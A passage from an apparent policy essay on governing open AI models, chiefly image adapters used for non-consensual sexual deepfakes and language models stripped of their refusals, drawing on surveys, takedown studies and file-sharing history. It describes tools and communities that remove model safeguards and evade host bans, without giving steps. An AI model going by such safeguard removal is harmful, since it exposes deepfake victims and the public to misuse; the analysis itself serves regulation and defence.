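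Saved adapters also go out of date. Each depicts one person and works with one family of image models, so its owner needs a new one to target someone else or use a better generator. A ban that doesn't remove old copies can still help if it slows the making of new models. At almost 2,400 uploads a month, people would have replaced all 50,000 deleted models in about 21 months. Nobody has published a count of the models made since the ban.

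The MrDeepFakes study comes closest to measuring the harm, but it counted posts and requests for images rather than model files. Someone whose request on 4chan succeeds gets the image without having to use a model.

### When a reduction lasts

Takedowns work best on people with little skill or commitment. Small customers left the darknet markets, and most visitors to the seized attack services did not follow them to their new addresses. If the same is true of AI models, removing them will do far more to reduce sexual deepfakes than to prevent a single catastrophic attack.

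The number of substitutes matters just as much. Kamachee and colleagues describe what happened when Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Users complained that the new version was useless for pornography, but they could keep using the old one. Civitai has only 186 sexual models built on version 2, compared with 37,075 built on version 1 and 19,015 built on SDXL, the next major version, which apparently dropped the filter. The filter seems to have worked on version 2, but it could not reduce misuse much while an unfiltered version was easy to get.

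Substitutes for adapters are also getting better. A general image editor, like most of those that AI Forensics tested, can undress a person in a photograph without any file made for that person. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) notes that the testers did not have to get around a safeguard. Closed services can be substitutes too. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak of its misuse in the winter of 2025–26. A host that removes every adapter of a real person but leaves such editors running may prevent fewer images each year as the editors improve.

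The evidence for repeated action is mixed. The second wave against attack services had almost no effect, perhaps because the remaining operators were the most committed and had prepared for it. Vu and colleagues suggest that wearing them down may take more waves, but also describe a cheap British campaign that ran continuously for six months from December 2017. Police bought search advertisements warning that such attacks were illegal, and attacks on British targets stayed level while they rose elsewhere. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped.

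Hosts can act continuously at much lower cost than police can. Civitai recorded a hash of each model it deleted. If it shared that list, Hugging Face and Tensor.Art could automatically block unchanged copies at upload. A determined uploader could alter a file to avoid the match, so the list would need regular additions. Even so, fewer deleted models would return, and several substitute sites would block them at the same time. In 2025, by contrast, users had about two months to move from Civitai to Tensor.Art before Tensor.Art changed its rules.

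## What happens when many people support what the regulator forbids?

A shared list of banned files works best when few people try to evade it, which depends partly on whether people think the ban is fair. When Civitai deleted models, hundreds of people volunteered to save them. Police and hosts can deal with a few stubborn rule-breakers, but it is much less clear that they could enforce a rule that millions of people think is wrong.

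### Three kinds of support

Some people see little wrong with a particular harmful use of AI. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) cites research by Asher Flynn and colleagues in which people who had made sexual deepfakes said their reasons included curiosity and experimentation, and sometimes called it a joke. Such people may have no opinion about AI regulation.

Other people make and share altered models because they oppose what they call censorship. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines 134 posts and 2,270 comments, written between March 2023 and January 2025, from a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members complained of "paternalistic" filters and defended uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play. Many ran models locally for reasons unrelated to refusals. One wanted to protect the privacy of therapy patients,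 and another was tired of unannounced updates that broke their work. Members worried little about misuse because, they argued, bad actors will always exist. The researchers chose heavily discussed threads, so the study is a good guide to the arguments people make but can't show how many members agree with them.

Finally, some firms and governments value open models and reject rules that would also curb abuse. Nvidia campaigned to keep open models out of the American government's review. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave grants to open-source developers, including one who makes altered models, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* defends open weights as a way for poorer countries to have their own AI, but accepts that they also let people remove safeguards.

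Only the people in the first group approve of the misuse itself. Someone can hate deepfakes and still object when officials pressure a company to withdraw a model. In *Don't Jawbone AI Companies*, Mchangama criticises Senator Marsha Blackburn for telling Google to shut down its open model Gemma, which had invented defamatory stories about her. Google disabled consumer access the next day. Mchangama objects to government pressure on speech, which doesn't imply sympathy for defamation.

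The makers of altered models mostly say they care about who controls the models. The developer funded by Andreessen Horowitz wrote, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He told 404 Media that he does not oppose safety training but thinks whoever runs a service should decide on it, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each set their own limits. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR, the American public radio network, that a few large companies decide what is acceptable. He fears that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their power would become entrenched.

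These public statements may leave out less flattering motives, since the people making them have reputations to protect, but they fit earlier research. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied people who worked on an open-source deepfake tool. Coraline Ada Ehmke summarises the four arguments the participants used to disclaim responsibility: free software should be usable for any purpose, openness is good in itself, technology is just a tool, and someone else would have built it anyway. Yet in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) review the research and report that the participants were also seriously worried about misuse and had thought about consent.

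### Why support could defeat central control

The argument that popular support defeats central oversight has three premises:

1. Central oversight relies on most people obeying without anyone checking.
2. When many people support a forbidden activity, fewer of them obey unasked, and some step in to replace whoever the regulator stops.
3. The regulator can investigate only a limited number of cases.

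If all three are true, the regulator has to let much of the activity continue or watch people far more closely.

For illustration, suppose a country has 40 million adults and its police can investigate 10,000 cases of a forbidden use each year.

| Adults who obey unasked | Adults who don't | Share the police can investigate in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 40,000 | 25% |
| 99% | 400,000 | 2.5% |
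| 90% | 4,000,000 | 0.25% |

The middle row is the most worrying for a regulator, because support from just one adult in a hundred is enough to overwhelm the police.

The criminologist Mark Kleiman pointed out that when more people break a rule and the number of investigators stays the same, each offender is less likely to be caught, which can encourage others to break it too. If most people obey because they agree with the rule, the police can concentrate on the rest, who then have more reason to stop.

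### What people think of sexual deepfakes

Umbach and colleagues ran the broadest survey of attitudes. In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States. YouGov explained that AI can swap a pornographic actor's face for someone else's, then asked whether various acts should be crimes. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (sure the act should be legal) to 2 (sure it should be a crime).

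The average score was above zero for every act in every country. People were most lenient about viewing, which scored 0.68 points lower than sharing when the victim was an ordinary person. They judged making a deepfake 0.56 points less harshly than secretly filming someone. Whether the victim was a celebrity made almost no difference.

Later studies found similar attitudes. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, described scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned sexual deepfakes, but thought making one for personal use was less unacceptable than distributing it. Brigham, Wei and colleagues, in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans to imagine deepfakes of themselves. Most strongly opposed making and sharing them, though some were more tolerant of people looking for them. A law against sharing therefore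 has more support than a law against private use, and is easier to enforce.

The results of a survey commissioned by British police sound much less reassuring. For *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025. About 25% accepted, or felt neutral about, viewing, making, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented. Men under 45 were more likely to find all of these acts acceptable, as were people who watched pornography or held misogynistic views.

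The 25% figure combines people who approve with people who are neutral. In one scenario, given in the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), someone makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells them about it, and shares it with other people after an argument. Thirteen per cent said this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and a further 9% were neutral.

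In the same survey, 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. If 25% were accepting or neutral, at least

92% + 25% − 100% = 17%

must have held both views. Most of the tolerant group, then, were not denying the harm. They may have thought it too small to justify a law, since most respondents considered having a phone stolen more harmful. Only 14% knew the current law on deepfakes, so some of the tolerance may come from ignorance and could be fairly easy to change.

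Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons*, 87% said that AI companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of adults, and only 5% disagreed. People seem to be stricter about what a company may offer than what a person may do, and this favours rules for hosts and app makers over rules for users.

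Teenagers may be the most important group to track. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI pornography, which may include pictures of themselves or of invented people. Of those who had seen such material, 82% wanted a ban on making it without consent. But 23% thought AI nudes were less harmful than real ones "because no one gets hurt".

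Large majorities therefore support the rules, yet the number of people who break them can still be unmanageable. In the ten-country survey, 1.0% of respondents admitted to having made deepfake pornography. In the police survey, 5% had made a deepfake of some kind, and 34% of those had made a sexual one of someone they knew. That comes to

5% × 34% = 1.7%

of the sample, or about 29 people. England and Wales have roughly 50 million people aged 16 and over, so the same share would be about 850,000, with a plausible range from half a million to 1.2 million. Some of the people depicted may have agreed, and some respondents probably lied in one direction or the other. But England and Wales have fewer than 150,000 police officers for crime of every kind.

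For now, most cases never reach those officers. According to the NPCC, only 4% of people who reported intimate image abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British charity service, also reported it to the police. More officers would achieve little until more victims go to the police.

### Fear of punishment and belief in the rule

The first premise is that people mostly obey voluntarily. The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and about half of them again a year later. People said they broke the law less often if they thought the authorities were legitimate or the offence was immoral. How likely they thought they were to be caught made less difference.

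Tyler also found that people judge authorities largely by how they make decisions. People are more willing to accept an unwelcome decision if officials listen, explain themselves and treat everyone alike. By that standard, Hugging Face made a mistake when it removed one stripped version of GLM-5.3 without explanation and left similar ones online. People who already suspect censorship will see arbitrary removals as confirmation.

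Tyler relied on what people said about themselves, and some other trait, such as respectability, may lead people both to trust the police and to avoid littering. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed this research in 2017 and concluded that it had not shown that fairer treatment makes people more law-abiding.

A Danish experiment with about 40,000 taxpayers, which Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, suggests that the fear of being caught matters more. Tax evasion was close to zero on income that employers and banks reported to the authorities, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Many of these people presumably had the same opinion of the tax system whichever kind of income they were reporting. Using a model at home resembles the second kind of income, because nobody else reports it. A regulator therefore depends most on people's belief in the rule when it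 can't easily observe what they do, and the Danish result suggests that belief alone will leave a good deal of cheating.

### Who replaces the people a regulator stops

The second premise has better support on the supply side. 10a Labs found that the number of people making stripped models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055 in the few months after an automated tool appeared in late 2025. A regulator who stopped the ten busiest makers would probably not reduce the choice of models for long. The tool's developer also told NPR that he is working to keep it available if hosts start removing altered models.

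Stripped models would remain available even if 99% of people disapproved of them, because the remaining 1% would include more than enough makers and everyone else could download their work. Repackaging is harder to replace because three accounts do about half of it, though a committed volunteer could automate the same job.

Government and commercial demand can also sustain a supply of restricted goods. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

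Replacements are not always as good as the original. Members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied predicted that removing models from Hugging Face and GitHub would create a black market, and said they would trust files from "a random torrent" much less. They meant this as an argument against regulation, since people might download malware. But the same fear would stop some people from downloading at all.

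### What happened when millions of people shared music

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but a central server kept the index of who had what. That gave the record companies an obvious target. They sued, a court ordered Napster to block their songs, and the service closed in July 2001, a few months after its audience peaked at about 26 million.

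Users moved to services such as Kazaa, which had no single index to switch off. The record companies' American trade group then began suing the users themselves. It sued 261 people in September 2003 and had pursued about 35,000 by the time it abandoned the campaign in 2008.

The lawsuits had an effect, at least at first. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, though some people may have stopped admitting it. By early 2005 the figure was back up to 22%, although that included people who paid for their downloads. Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked more than 2,000 people on a file-sharing network and found that most of them shared fewer songs after the legal threats. But they also found that plenty of music was still available, since only a few people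 have to keep sharing a song for others to download it.

The record companies had nothing like the capacity to sue everyone. Pew's 29% represented about 35 million adults, so even five years of lawsuits reached only about

35,000 ÷ 35,000,000 = 0.1%

of them. They also had little moral authority with the people they were suing. In another Pew survey in 2003, 67% of downloaders said they didn't care whether the music was under copyright.

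Sweden provides a cleaner test because an April 2009 law suddenly made file-sharers easier to identify. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% over the first six months. The effect then almost disappeared, which they attribute to weak enforcement.

Legal services probably did more lasting good. Apple's iTunes store opened in 2003 and Spotify in 2008, and both were easier to use than the pirate networks. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel later found that streaming on Spotify displaced piracy but also paid downloads. Conversely, when the American network NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, piracy of them rose by about 11%, according to Brett Danaher and colleagues.

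The comparison with AI is useful but limited, because legal services could sell music fans the songs they wanted but cannot sell a man a sexual image of a colleague who has not agreed to it. Legal alternatives may work better for people who want fiction, role-play or security tools that refuse less. If mainstream companies served adults and vetted professionals better, fewer of them would need stripped models, and the police would have a smaller group to worry about.

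File-sharers were also easier to catch than people who run models at home, because they had to offer songs to strangers, which let investigators record their internet addresses. But the surveys show far more disapproval of sexual deepfakes than there ever was of free music, so a regulator starts with more public support.

### Obstacles, norms and victims

Supporters of oversight can accept that some people will always evade a rule and still think it worth having, because small obstacles stop a surprising number of people. Even on a forum for enthusiasts, Lee and colleagues found members complaining that open models were hard to install, and one called the process "a usability nightmare". Someone with a passing interest would presumably give up sooner. This argument is strong for casual deepfakes but barely applies to the people who write the installation guides.

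Opinions can also change after a law changes. When England banned smoking in enclosed workplaces and pubs in 2007, inspectors found that about 98% of premises complied in the first year, even though millions of people still smoked. However, a pub landlord can see and smell a breach and has a business to lose, while there is no equivalent of the landlord when a person uses a model alone.

Norms can also move the other way. Wagner and Cetinic report that the share of images Civitai classified as unsuitable for general viewing rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Most of these images may not depict real people, but someone who joined in late 2024 would have found a community where sexual images were the norm.

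Victims can be protected even when some people think they don't deserve it. The law punishes burglars whether or not they agree with it, and a platform can remove a fake nude whatever the person who posted it thinks. StopNCII, a service run by the charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline, lets adults create a hash of an intimate image on their own device, and participating platforms use the hash to block copies. The NPCC says the police are exploring a similar approach for investigations, so that fewer people would have to look at the image and a victim might avoid having it shown in court. That could raise the 4% reporting rate.

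### When one supporter is enough

Hardly anyone supports using AI for mass murder. In YouGov's British poll, 92% to 97% of people agreed with each existing safeguard they were asked about, including the one against giving instructions for making weapons. Most of the rest were probably unsure or disliked filters in general.

Even very rare support is dangerous, though, when a single event can cause the harm. If one adult in ten million wanted to cause mass deaths, a country with 40 million adults would have four such people. They could act without wider support by downloading a model that someone else had stripped of its safeguards and shared out of a sincere belief in free information. Public horror at an attack would not restrict the supply of such models, because the people who shared them never supported the attack.

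Broad disapproval also gives the police many potential informants. A friend, a laboratory supplier or a forum moderator who would never report someone for writing erotica might well report someone who was trying to grow a pathogen. A regulator that treats every user of altered models as a suspect risks losing that help. A narrow rule against models with dangerous biological capabilities would also give opponents of "censorship" less to object to than a ban on all stripped models, although some would still object.

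### Sharing oversight with communities

A regulator that can't watch everyone and needs people's cooperation can sensibly give some of the work to forum moderators, who already know the members and notice changes early. In an experiment on a Reddit science forum with 13 million subscribers, J. Nathan Matias found that posting the rules at the top of a discussion made newcomers about eight percentage points more likely to follow them and brought more newcomers into the discussions. A model-sharing site could easily post its rules on its upload page, though people who want to make deepfakes may be less cooperative than people who want to talk about science.

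Trusted reporters are organisations with a record of accurate complaints. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can give this status to expert bodies such as a victims' charity, and platforms must then deal with their notices first. The reporters must publish a yearly report on their work and can lose their status if too many of their notices are wrong. This system would suit sexual deepfakes, because a charity can recognise a pattern across many victims. The charity would need money to pay people to look at the material all day.

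The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known account of how communities can govern themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described about a hundred fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who had fought over the best places to fish. They began drawing lots for places and moving to the next place each day. They needed hardly any outside policing, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good place would find any cheat there. Ostrom found that such lasting arrangements tend to have rules that the users help to write, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences.

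Small penalties for a first offense seem sensible for makers of altered models, since 61% of those in the 10a Labs study had published only one. A warning might be enough for many of them. The regulator could also work with repackagers. One community of about 4,000 members converts models for Apple computers, and 218 of its conversions in the study were of stripped models. It could agree to refuse models built for abuse and keep converting the rest, and it would lose little by doing so.

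But the fishers of Alanya were protecting themselves from one another. A woman in a deepfake is usually not a member of the forum that made it, and the members lose nothing when she is hurt. Such a forum can be well governed and still do great harm, as the volunteers who rescued Civitai's models showed when they organised to defeat a ban. Any shared arrangement must therefore give outsiders some power, for instance by letting victims' groups help write the rules and appeal to a regulator when moderators ignore them.

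Ostrom's broader idea was polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority at different levels do what each does best. Her research on American police in the 1970s found that small and medium-sized departments were often better at patrolling, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. For open models, communities could handle labelling and minor breaches, hosts could share lists of banned files, and a national regulator could check their work and deal with the gravest cases itself. Some failure under this arrangement is acceptable when the harm is additive, because one negligent forum doesn't undo the good done by the others. It would not be acceptable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because a single community that disagreed with the rule could publish the model for everyone.
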